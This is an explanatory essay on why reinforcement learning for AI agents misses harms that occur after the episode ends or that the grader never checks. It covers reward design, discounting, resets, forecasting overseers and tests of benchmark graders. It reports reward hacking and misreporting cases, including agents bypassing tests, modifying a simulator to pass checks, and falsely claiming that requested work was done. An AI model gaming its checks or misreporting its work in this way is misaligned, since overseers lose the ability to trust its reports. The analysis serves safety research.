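# How reinforcement learning misses harms outside the episode or the grader's view

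## How reinforcement learning penalizes harm

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the system so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. It is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It matters a great deal for agents, which are models that run commands, edit files, fill in web forms and keep going until they finish a task or give up.

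Reinforcement learning is appealing largely because developers can score results instead of spelling out the right behavior step by step. But an agent can do damage on the way to a good result, and training directly discourages that damage only if it lowers the score. Suppose an agent deletes a backup to free disk space, or leaves a security hole that an attacker finds a month later. If nothing in training deducts points for this, the attempt scores as well as one that did no damage.

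Reinforcement learning may make agents careful only about what someone checks. Part of the argument for this follows almost directly from how rewards are calculated. The rest depends on how far habits learned in training spread to new situations, which is a contested empirical question.

### One attempt at fixing a bug

In an agent that fixes software bugs, for example, the language model supplies a policy, which is a learned rule for choosing actions. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has in front of it (the bug report, the files it has opened, the output of its last command). The agent then draws one action at random according to these probabilities. Training changes the probabilities.

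*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs such attempts. Each task comes with a written bug report, a copy of the code at a fixed version, a software image and a set of tests. The system uses the image to build a sandbox, an isolated container in which the agent can run commands and edit files over many turns. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, the set of edits the agent made to the code. It then applies the patch and runs the tests in a separate sandbox built from the same image. A patch scores zero if it fails the tests or cannot be applied. The trainer then releases both sandboxes, and whatever else the agent did in its container disappears with them. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, so nobody watches the agents as they work.

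An episode is one such attempt, from the starting state to the score and the reset. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes the unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess, from the "incentivized episode", which is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the training update. The two often match because developers tend to give the reward and reset the environment at the same point, but they can differ, and Carlsmith warns against assuming that they match.

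The reward is the number an attempt earns, and the grader is whatever assigns that number. Here the grader is a test suite, but it could also be a program that checks the final state of a machine, another model acting as judge, or a human rater. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that practitioners widely regard whether a test suite passes as the most reliable reward available for coding tasks of this kind. In the typical formal version, given in *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), the reward is 0 at every step until the last, when it is either 0 or 1. This is an outcome-based reward, since it depends on the result and not on how the agent got there.

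### The update

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and θ for the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. After an episode with reward R, the simplest form of the update, known as the policy gradient, changes the parameters by

Δθ = α · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that most steeply raises the log-probability of the action the agent took at step t. The sum runs over all the steps of the episode. The step size α is a small constant, and the baseline b is roughly the reward expected on this task. Training pushes the log-probability of each action the agent took up if the attempt's reward exceeds the baseline and down if it falls short, in proportion to the difference.

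A common way to set the baseline is to run several attempts at the same task and average their rewards. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 16 attempts per task to train coding agents at Xiaomi. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so the multiplier (R − b) is +0.75 for each passing attempt and −0.25 for each failing one.

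Suppose that in one of the four passing attempts the agent also wiped a directory of experiment results that had nothing to do with the bug. The tests never touch that directory, so the attempt earns a reward of 1 and a multiplier of +0.75, like the other three. The multiplier applies to every action in the episode, including the deletion, and the formula has no term for the damage. If the grader did check the directory and scored the attempt 0 because of the deletion, the group average would drop to 3/16 and the multiplier on the deletion would be about −0.19. The update therefore penalizes a harm only if it lowers the reward R of the attempt in which it occurs.

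Dong and colleagues change the training recipe to address the same gap. With plain pass-or-fail rewards, training has no signal that favors a clean, targeted fix over one with unnecessary or out-of-scope changes. They add a second grader, a model that inspects the passing attempts, ranks them on qualities that include unintended side effects, and shifts credit toward the better ones. They apply this correction to the multiplier instead of the reward, but it is not a separate route into the update, because they show that an exactly equivalent change to the reward exists.

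Developers can make the penalty much blunter. In the tasks of *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the specification states what must not change (a frame condition), tests enforce it, and a single regression (something that used to work and no longer does) sets the whole reward to zero. This severe penalty gives the agent a strong reason not to break the protected behavior, but it depends on someone having written a test for that behavior.

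Training recipes often contain other terms, such as a penalty for long attempts or for drifting too far from the starting model. A drift penalty may preserve care that the model already had, but neither penalty depends directly on whether the model deleted a directory.

It would be a mistake to read the +0.75 on the deletion as proof that training teaches agents to delete things. That is one attempt. Over many attempts, deletions will turn up in failures as well as successes, and if they have no bearing on success the pushes cancel on average. What matters is the correlation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make this precise with an equation borrowed from evolutionary biology:

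ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how much of some trait an output has, ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability, and ΔT is the resulting change in the trait's average level. A trait that no one rewards can rise because it tends to accompany success, or fall because it tends to accompany failure. One experiment tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers, not for following hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. Carelessness could rise the same way if careless attempts pass more often than careful ones, and fall if they pass less often.

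### Side effects and recklessness

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They write that the robot will probably knock over the vase if it gets reward only for moving the box. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every such disruption. They argue that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest. An agent might therefore accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

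A side effect is a change the agent makes that is not part of its task, and many side effects are harmless. *13.10 Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot that should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants. Amodei and colleagues similarly conceded that people want to avoid negative externalities, the costs an activity imposes on others, rather than side effects as such, and that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes. They still expected side effects to be bad on average, because a random disturbance moves the world away from a state that people have already arranged partly to their liking.

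OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent trained on the game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players because the game gave points for hitting targets and not for progress around the course.

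The boat agent both hacked its reward and did harm that went unpenalized. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the task to require, as the boat agent did when it circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race. An earlier version of Amazon's coding agent also did this by using a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so the trainer now leaves such files out of the patch. Harm can go unpenalized even without reward hacking. The agent that wiped the results directory did fix the bug, so it would have received full marks on even a perfectly accurate test of the fix.

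Recklessness means taking an avoidable risk of serious harm to finish a task or finish it sooner. Deleting a directory without listing its contents is reckless if a quick look would have shown that it held someone's only copy of their results. The agent need not want to hurt anyone. Often no harm follows, since most directories that look like junk contain nothing important. An outcome-based reward scores the result rather than the decision to take the risk, so an agent that takes a bad risk and gets lucky receives as much reward as one that checks first.

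### Four ways a harm goes missing

Some harms come after the end of the episode. Imagine that the agent's patch opens a database connection for every visitor to a website and never closes it. The tests take two minutes and pass. On a live server the connections would run out in three days, long after the trainer has wiped the sandbox. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of a 2022 white paper, makes the general point that agents can push costs outside the time horizon their designers chose. (Many designs also discount later rewards, which shrinks a late harm even when it falls inside the episode.)

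Other harms happen outside the training environment. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a training platform that runs up to 3,200 containers on one machine, and they warn that agents may exhaust resources or corrupt filesystems and so disrupt other workloads. An agent whose runaway process slows down the others can still fix its own bug and earn its reward, which depends on its own tests. DeepSeek uses access controls to contain the damage. Training also cannot penalize a harm that the environment gives the agent no way to cause. For example, Amazon's default setup for coding tasks blocks outgoing network connections from every sandbox. An agent trained there cannot email ten thousand customers by mistake, so it cannot lose reward for doing so.

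A harm can also go unpenalized when it occurs inside the environment during the episode, if the grader doesn't check for it. The wiped results directory is an example. Amazon's pipeline transfers only the patch from the agent's sandbox to the one where the tests run. If the agent killed a service or deleted files outside the code repository, the tests would miss it, because they run in a fresh container where the service and files are intact.

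Reinforcement learning can also miss harms to people whose interests the reward does not represent. Say a user asks an agent to collect prices from the web, and the reward is the number of correct prices it returns. The agent sends thousands of requests a second to a small shop's website, and the site goes down. The grader may have a complete log of the requests and error messages, but more visibility would not help because the reward gives no weight to the shop's downtime. An agent's principals are the people and organizations whose instructions it acts on, such as its developer, operator or user. The shop's owner is a third party, meaning someone who is affected by the agent but is not one of its principals.

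Real cases combine these gaps. A leak of customer records may surface months later, on a network that training never included, and harm people who have never heard of the agent. Identifying the gaps still helps, because each needs a different fix. A longer episode would catch the unclosed connections but would not help the shop. A stricter grader could protect the results directory, but it cannot inspect an email system that the container lacks.

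### The argument

The pieces so far fit into an argument with four premises.

1. Direct training pressure on an agent comes only through the reward.
2. The reward reflects only graded consequences within the episode.
3. Many serious harms are not among those consequences.
4. Care does not spread by itself from graded harms to ungraded ones.
5. Therefore, agents become careful only about what is checked.

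Premise 1 restates the update formula, and it needs the word "direct" because traits can also change indirectly. Soubki and colleagues' models came to follow wrong hints without being rewarded for following hints as such. The premise would be false if it said that reward alone shapes behavior and left no room for such correlations.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition if "episode" is used in Carlsmith's sense, but he points out an exception. A supervisor who forecasts well can penalize an action today for damage it would do next month. The reward then depends on the predicted harm rather than the actual harm, so it is only as good as the prediction. Anyone who relies on premise 2 should therefore count forecasts among the things a grader can check.

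How many harms escape penalty, and how serious they are, depends on the training setup. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. The agent modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. The paper also stresses that developers can typically patch a reward to rule out any particular failure once they have identified it. That seems right, and it makes premise 3 weak for any harm one can name. The premise is stronger for harms that nobody has named yet, or that are impractical to test for on every one of several million attempts.

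The conclusion is about what reinforcement learning adds. The first three premises establish only that certain harms put no direct pressure on the policy during this stage, which doesn't determine how the finished agent behaves. A language model enters this stage with habits from earlier training, some of them cautious, and the premises don't imply that it will lose those habits or fail to gain new ones.

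Premise 4 has to bridge that gap, and it is the most disputed of the four. One reason to doubt it is that the same parameters produce all of the agent's actions, so an update that changes the probability of one action also changes the probabilities of others, in situations the grader never scored. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a model in which the effects of training can spread this way. A principal trains an agent in some situations, and the agent revises its underlying bias in response and carries the revised bias into situations where it had no training. The benefit of this spread depends on what the principal can assume about the agent's possible biases, and there is no benefit if any bias is possible.

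## Harms that arrive after the episode ends

A patch that leaves a database connection open for every visitor can pass two minutes of tests and then take the website down three days later. Training could miss the crash because it gives little weight to distant events (discounting) or because it stops counting rewards before the crash happens (truncation). Today's recipes for training language-model agents rely mostly on truncation, which is harsher because it ignores everything after the cutoff.

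### Discounting and truncation

Many reinforcement learning algorithms judge an action by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with distant rewards scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₖ is the reward k steps from now, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. A reward k steps away has weight γᵏ. A penalty 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.007 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.61 at γ = 0.999, so a small change in γ can decide whether a late penalty matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives a mathematical reason to discount, which is that discounting keeps the return finite in a task that goes on forever.

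An episode with a fixed end can use a discount factor of γ = 1 because the sum of rewards stops at the last step. Every reward up to then counts in full, but a penalty that arrives later doesn't count at all, however large it is. Discounting without a cutoff reduces the weight of later rewards but never to zero, so a large enough penalty can still outweigh an earlier gain. At γ = 0.99, for example, a penalty of 200 points that arrives 500 steps later outweighs an immediate gain of 1 point.

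Nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Most give a single reward at the end, so every action in an attempt has the same return, however early it came. One reason for not discounting is that the popular method of comparing a group of attempts at the same task leaves no sequence of rewards to discount. *GEM* (2025), which presents a suite of training environments, points out that this method treats each whole attempt as one action.

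Discounting also seems to hurt performance on long tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to carry out requests in a simulated collection of apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of tasks completed by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, with the largest gain for the largest model. They attribute this to a "length tax", meaning that when γ is below 1, credit for success shrinks with every turn between an action and the end, so the same useful action earns less in a longer attempt. With discounting, the two smaller models learned to finish in 9 and 20 percent fewer turns than models trained with the standard group method, and the losses were mainly on medium and hard tasks.

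Developers sometimes want a model to finish in few turns. In one experiment in *GEM*, a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Lower values of the discount factor γ pushed it toward binary search, which halves the range with each guess and needs the fewest turns.

Discounting also discourages care, because checking takes turns. An agent that lists a directory's contents before deleting it uses one more turn than an agent that just deletes it. At γ = 0.95, that extra turn means every earlier action gets 5 percent less credit for success. Discounting can therefore shrink the penalty for late harms and also reduce the agent's reward for taking the precautions that would prevent them. Setting γ to 1 removes both problems within the episode, but the agent still receives no penalty for a crash on day three, after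 the episode has ended.

### Where the episode stops

An episode usually ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns, as in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026). Tests of the environment's state at that moment give a reward of 0 or 1. The agent therefore has some control over when the episode ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* contrasts this with classic reinforcement learning, in which the environment typically decides.

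Suppose an agent starts a background job that will fill the disk within an hour, then declares the task complete. When the tests run, the disk still has plenty of room. Waiting an hour would reveal the problem, but the agent would gain nothing by waiting and might lose the reward if the disk filled before the tests ran.

The turn limit matters for attempts that the agent does not end itself. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a framework for training online research agents, limited attempts to 40 turns and responses to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in its first stage, then raised the limits to 60 turns and 48,000 tokens in its second. The share of attempts that exceeded the length limit fell from about 28 percent to 2 percent as training removed repetitive loops.

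Developers have good reasons to tune limits on episode length to the task. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that raising the cap from 10 tool calls to 40, while also allowing more text, lifted a model's success rate on real programming tasks from 3 percent to 22 percent. In a simple text game, most of the benefit came from allowing up to twice as many steps as the shortest solution needed. A limit chosen this way reflects how long the work takes, but damage can take much longer to show up.

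Trainers must also decide what to do with attempts that hit the limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives zero reward to a negotiation that overflows the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) masks cut-off attempts, which means it leaves them out of the policy update but still counts them in the group's average. Masking ruined a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026) because many legitimate attempts were long and the trainer threw most of the batch away.

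Masking also discards penalties. If the agent wipes a directory and then runs out of turns, the penalty can't discourage the deletion even if the grader detects it, because the masked attempt never directly updates the policy. Assigning zero reward instead discourages everything in the attempt, but it would do so whether or not the directory survived. Neither method estimates what would have happened next.

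### Looking past a time limit

Some algorithms do include such an estimate. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate tasks that really end at the limit from tasks that the developer interrupts for convenience, often to give the agent a fresh starting point. They argue that the learning algorithm should handle the two differently. For a real ending, the target value for the agent's last action is just the reward it earned:

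y = r

For an interruption, they add an estimate of what the agent could have gone on to earn:

y = r + γ · v(s′)

Here s′ is the state the interruption left the agent in, and v(s′) is the algorithm's current estimate of the return from that state. The technique is called bootstrapping because the algorithm uses its own estimates as part of the target.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" describes a toy problem called Last Moment. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave state B, and it loses 1 point on every step there. If the episode really ends after T steps, the best policy is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, because the episode then ends before the first penalty. An agent that can see how much time remains can learn this policy.

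If we now treat the limit as an interruption, with γ = 0.99, losing a point on every step forever has a discounted value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The jump is then worth 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98, while staying put forever is worth 0, so the agent should never jump.

The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". Bootstrapping can prevent such short-sighted behavior even when training episodes are short. With it, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

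Pardo and colleagues also warn that a real deadline can encourage an agent to take more risks as the deadline approaches. In their test problem, a car in a slow queue must reach an exit. Waiting in line has a 50 percent chance of moving the car up one place. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance, but also a 10 percent chance of a collision that ends the episode. An agent that could see the time remaining learned to base its decisions to overtake on the time and distance left. By the same logic, a coding agent with two turns left might skip a backup that it would have made with twenty turns left.

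Bootstrapping accounts for late harms only when they would reduce the agent's reward. If we change one number in Last Moment so that state B hurts a stranger but doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the value of B is 0, the jump is worth 1, and bootstrapping leads the agent to jump. Likewise, if no grader would ever deduct points for the website's crash on day three, even a perfect estimate of the agent's future reward leaves the crash out.

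Language-model agents pose further obstacles to bootstrapping. It applies when an episode is interrupted, but an agent that submits a patch and declares itself finished has reached a real ending under the rules of the task. The group methods described earlier also don't learn a value estimate to add at the cutoff. A value estimate has to come from experience. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and suggest varying the starting states so that the agent sees more of the environment. To learn how much harm leaked connections do, an agent might need some episodes that start on a server that has been running for three days.

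### What a reset removes

The reset at the end of an episode lets the trainer run many attempts from the same point and compare them fairly. It also erases any damage the agent did, so the agent never has to work on the disk it filled yesterday or look for the backup it deleted last week. Human programmers learn a good deal from living with their old code, and resets prevent the agent from learning this way.

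Ending the episode also leaves out slower changes in the world around the agent. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* gives the example of a news recommender trained to get clicks, which may lead editors to write more attention-grabbing headlines. A training setup that assumes a fixed stock of articles would miss this effect.

Without resets between attempts, leftover damage could lower the scores of later attempts, but the update described in the previous section still wouldn't penalize the action that caused the damage. Each attempt's reward changes the probabilities of only the actions in that attempt. If Monday's agent deletes a backup and Tuesday's agent fails because the backup is gone, the update penalizes Tuesday's actions and leaves Monday's good score unchanged.

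### One day's agent and the next

Carlsmith describes a dilemma in which an agent can, each day, either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The developer calls each day an episode. Does training push the agent to be generous?

He calls the developer's unit the "intuitive episode". The incentivized episode can be shorter or longer than that, but never longer than the training run. In his example, a run starts on January 1, 2023 and finishes on July 1, so no update in that run can depend on consequences that come more than six months after an action. The incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but you can't determine its length from what a developer's code calls an "episode".

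Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. The reward at each step depends on the agent's current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
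| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The basic learners used γ = 0, so they were supposed to ignore the next step. Krueger and colleagues wanted them to defect, because they were testing whether the learners really were short-sighted. For late harms, however, defecting is the unwanted behavior, since it is like taking a shortcut that causes trouble as soon as the scoring is over.

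Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient method almost always learned to defect, which strongly supports the basic claim about time boundaries. Defecting lowered their own reward on the next step, but they still did not learn to avoid it. A harm that arrives months later and falls on somebody else should influence this kind of training update even less.

Population-based training runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often cooperated, even though each learner's own updates ignored the future. Krueger and colleagues give two likely reasons. The replacement step selects over a longer period than the individual updates do, and an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperators tend to benefit from their own past choices. To test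 the effect of the longer period alone, they swapped the replacement step for an outer learning loop that maximized total reward over a set number of steps. The agents cooperated only when that number was greater than one.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes cooperated as well. An agent that usually cooperates mostly tries cooperating right after it has already cooperated, when rewards are higher, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. This happened in 10 of 30 runs when the experimenters started the agent in the cooperative state with a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that setup, the agent always learned to defect.

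In these small tests, the researchers largely removed the unwanted cooperation by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. A reset cuts the connection more completely, because when damage disappears at the end of each episode, even an algorithm that selects over many episodes cannot respond to it.

Selection over a longer period can discourage actions that reduce later reward, but it can also encourage harmful actions that increase it. In another experiment by Krueger and colleagues, a simulated news recommender was scored on how well it predicted which articles users would click. Population-based training made it more accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. A recommender can improve its predictions by changing who uses the service or what they like.

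Some recent training methods for language agents deliberately give an action credit for rewards in later episodes. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent up to three consecutive tries at a task and called each try an episode. An action in the first try earned credit for rewards in that try, plus 0.6 times the return from the second and 0.36 times the return from the third, so the incentivized episode was the whole series. *MAGE* (2026) similarly rewards improvement from one episode to the next.

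These methods show that the environment can reset while the agent's incentive continues. In the system that Jiang and colleagues built, each new try began from the same initial state, but the agent kept a record of earlier tries and its written reflections on them. A useful discovery in the first try could therefore raise the reward in the second, but breaking an object could not lower it, because the reset repaired the object. Extending credit across episodes helps with late harms only if the damage also persists across resets.

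Selection also happens outside the training run. If a company abandons a training recipe because last year's model destroyed customers' data, it is selecting on consequences that no episode contained. Carlsmith mentions researchers' choices among learning algorithms as selection of this kind, but he expects its effect to be weak compared with that of gradient updates. That sounds right for rare harms, because a developer chooses among a handful of recipes that differ in many ways, while a training run compares enormous numbers of attempts.

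### Penalizing a harm before it happens

A grader can penalize a harm it foresees, which is an exception to premise 2 and the most obvious objection to the argument. An experienced programmer who reads the leaky patch can see that the code never closes its connections and mark it down immediately.

In Carlsmith's example, a model acts at time 1, a supervisor predicts at time 2 how many gold coins the action will yield at time 5, and training applies the update at time 3. If the supervisor predicts perfectly, the update is identical to one made after the coins arrive. Carlsmith still defines the incentivized episode by actual causal influence and excludes predictions, but he stresses that predictions could produce models that pursue long-term results after training on short episodes. This keeps the definition simple, but a harm outside the incentivized episode can still reduce the agent's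 reward if the supervisor predicts it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind in which each action earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The optimizer ignores all rewards from later steps, so the agent learns about the future only from the overseer's forecasts. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The method worked even when the overseer's forecasts were noisy, and better forecasts produced better policies.

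Forecasts can therefore help, and the objection succeeds for harms that a grader can foresee with reasonable effort. But MONA restricts the agent to plans that look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop a single bad action that the overseer mistakenly approves. A patch with an unnoticed connection leak is one example.

Carlsmith makes a related point about training a model to serve a company's long-term interests. A supervisor may correctly predict that the model's behavior will make the company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also create harmful externalities. If the reward were assigned three years later, the supervisor could check. Forecasts are likely to be best for the results the grader is looking for and worse for everything else, including side effects.

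An agent can also learn to influence the forecast. *RLHS* (2025) looks at chatbots that advise customers and learn from satisfaction ratings given on the spot. At that moment customers can only rate how well they expect their decision to turn out, so a chatbot may earn higher ratings by making them too optimistic. (The proposed remedy, collecting ratings after a simulated outcome, is a way of lengthening the episode artificially.)

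A commenter on Carlsmith's post raises a deeper objection, arguing that we can know by definition which events do the incentivizing, but not what behavior they incentivize. For example, a developer could examine a model's internal workings and reward signs that it cares about the distant future. Everything that caused the reward would lie inside the episode, yet it would be odd to say that training put no direct pressure on the model to care about what comes later. On this view, what training incentivizes depends on how reliably a trait goes with whatever is rewarded, just as keeping x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two someone is trying to control.

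The database example shows why this is a good objection. Suppose the developer limits the test server to five open connections. The leaky patch now crashes within seconds and loses its reward. The crash on day three still doesn't influence training, but the same bug causes both crashes, so an agent that learns to close connections prevents both. Developers can use this approach wherever a late harm has an early symptom.

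Even granting the objection, the late harm itself has no influence on training. If the correlation fails, for example because the agent learns to close connections only when the limit is low, nothing that happens on day three will correct the agent. Carlsmith's definition helps identify where feedback stops, but it is a poor guide to everything an agent might learn from the feedback it does get. Carlsmith allows that a long-term goal may sometimes earn more reward in the short term than a short-term goal would.

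### What the agent may still learn

Training an agent within a time limit doesn't determine whether its goals will extend beyond that limit. Carlsmith illustrates this with a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward in training, so which one it learns might depend on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. He compares this with evolution, which has had only a few billion years to select for anything but has produced some people who plan for the next trillion.

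The same ambiguity applies to whether an agent cleans up after itself. An agent that pursued reward for its own sake would presumably clean up only when the mess would affect its score, while one that kept good habits from earlier training would always clean up. Both would earn full marks if the extra cleaning didn't lower their scores within the episode.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish a recommender with no incentive to change its users' preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The first may still change preferences by accident. Most late harms from a coding agent would presumably be accidents of this sort. Nobody rewards the agent for crashing a website on day three, so the time boundary gives it no motive to do so. But preventing the crash takes some care, and the agent can't learn that care from the crash itself, because it comes after the episode ends. The care has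 to come from a forecast, an early symptom or a habit the model already had.

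## Harms the grader cannot see

The bug-fixing agent deleted the directory of experiment results before the tests ran, so a longer episode would not have saved it. Catching harms like this depends on which parts of the outcome the grader examines, and most graders concentrate on the part that was requested.

### What must change and what must stay the same

A task specification has two parts. The postcondition is what must be true when the task is done, for example that a certain customer has received a $40 refund. The frame condition is what must stay unchanged, for example every other customer's balance. The frame condition also rules out making the requested change more than once. An agent that refunds the right customer twice has made the requested change, but it has also spent an extra $40 of the shop's money without being told to.

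Postconditions are easier to write because the request supplies most of the content. Someone who asks for a $40 refund names the customer and the amount, but not the thousands of other records that the agent could touch. Requiring that nothing else change would be too strict, since timestamps move, logs grow and the software automatically assigns new record numbers. Many tasks also have several acceptable results. So the person writing the grader must list either the permitted exceptions or the things to protect. This difficulty is known as the frame problem, which *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) traces to a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Hayes.

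*OSGuard* (2026) shows what it takes to list the things a grader should protect. It adds checks to existing computer-use tasks for particular hazards, such as changes to certain files, altered folder permissions and leaks of protected text. In one task, the user wants the YouTube entries cleared from a browsing history. The benchmark adds other entries to the history beforehand and checks that they are still there at the end. That check covers the history, but someone would have to write another to cover the bookmarks.

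Task writers may also feel it is unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it about. But if they spell out every rule in the instructions, the task no longer tests whether the agent would have been careful without being told.

### How a harm escapes the grade

Sometimes the harm leaves no trace in the evidence that reaches the grader. Amazon's tests, for instance, receive only the agent's patch. In other cases the evidence is there but no check covers it, as when a database contains a duplicate payment and no test counts payments. A human or model judge may also review the evidence and still miss the harm, such as a message sent to the wrong channel in a recording of 200 mouse clicks.

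Better judges won't help if the evidence never arrives, and more evidence won't help if nobody has written a check for it.

These harms can occur without reward hacking. Microsoft describes an agent that tells a hotel guest it has recorded a special request when the field in the booking is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might pass that run, but the agent would not have earned the pass because it did not do the requested work. An agent that records the request but also cancels another guest's booking has done the requested work and still caused harm.

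The agent can also cause harm that the grader misses without tampering with the grader, such as by editing the tests or overwriting the score. Developers can block tampering by keeping the grader where the agent can't reach it, but this doesn't prevent a duplicate payment, which never touches the grader. Abrich points out that audits for tricks that raise the score will miss the duplicate too, because a run with a duplicate payment gets the same score as an honest run.

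### Editing correct runs to test the graders

Abrich examined the graders of two benchmarks, or collections of tasks for comparing agents. In AppWorld, agents call the programming interfaces of simulated everyday apps, such as payment and music apps. In WorkArena, agents use a browser to fill in forms and place orders on ServiceNow, a platform for office work. Developers also turn both graders' verdicts into rewards for reinforcement learning.

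The method comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant bugs in a working program to find out how many their tests catch. Abrich took a benchmark's correct solution, made one edit by hand, ran the edited version from a fresh start and scored the result with the official grader. Some edits spoiled the requested work, for example by dropping the last write (an action that changes stored data), changing a written value, or claiming success without writing anything. Other edits left the requested work intact but added to it, by repeating the last write in AppWorld and, in WorkArena, by filling in a form field that the task never mentioned.

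An edit can be harmless, since an app may ignore a repeated command, for example, so a pass doesn't by itself prove that the grader made a mistake. Abrich therefore inspected the end state separately before calling the grader. For AppWorld, this meant comparing the number of changes to each database table with the number in the correct run, and for WorkArena, it meant reading back the saved record. A pass counted as wrong only if this inspection confirmed the planted error.

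| Planted error | AppWorld runs graded | AppWorld runs wrongly passed | WorkArena runs graded | WorkArena runs wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested work missing or incorrect | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change added | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with omissions or wrong values. WorkArena's grader rejected 84 of 93 such runs and passed the other nine, in which the omitted field already had the right value by default. Both graders checked the postcondition well, at least against these edits.

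AppWorld's tests passed 39 of the 48 runs with a repeated write. In 33 of those, the repeat added no counted change, so Abrich did not count them as grader mistakes. The other six were confirmed mistakes, covering all three variants of two task templates, one about requesting money for a work dinner and one about adding songs to a queue. The repeat changed the data in 5 of the 16 templates, and the tests caught it in three of those five. AppWorld's tests therefore check the frame condition but miss some violations.

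### One payment request too many

In the dinner task, the agent must request money on Venmo, a payment app, from each coworker who hasn't paid their share. The correct solution sends three requests. The edited run sends the last one twice, so one coworker receives two requests for the same meal.

The tests for this task check which database tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request. They then match each new request to an expected share by its receiver. The duplicate has the same receiver as the original, so the tests treat the two as a single entry and the comparison succeeds. The fourth request is still in the database, but no test counts the requests.

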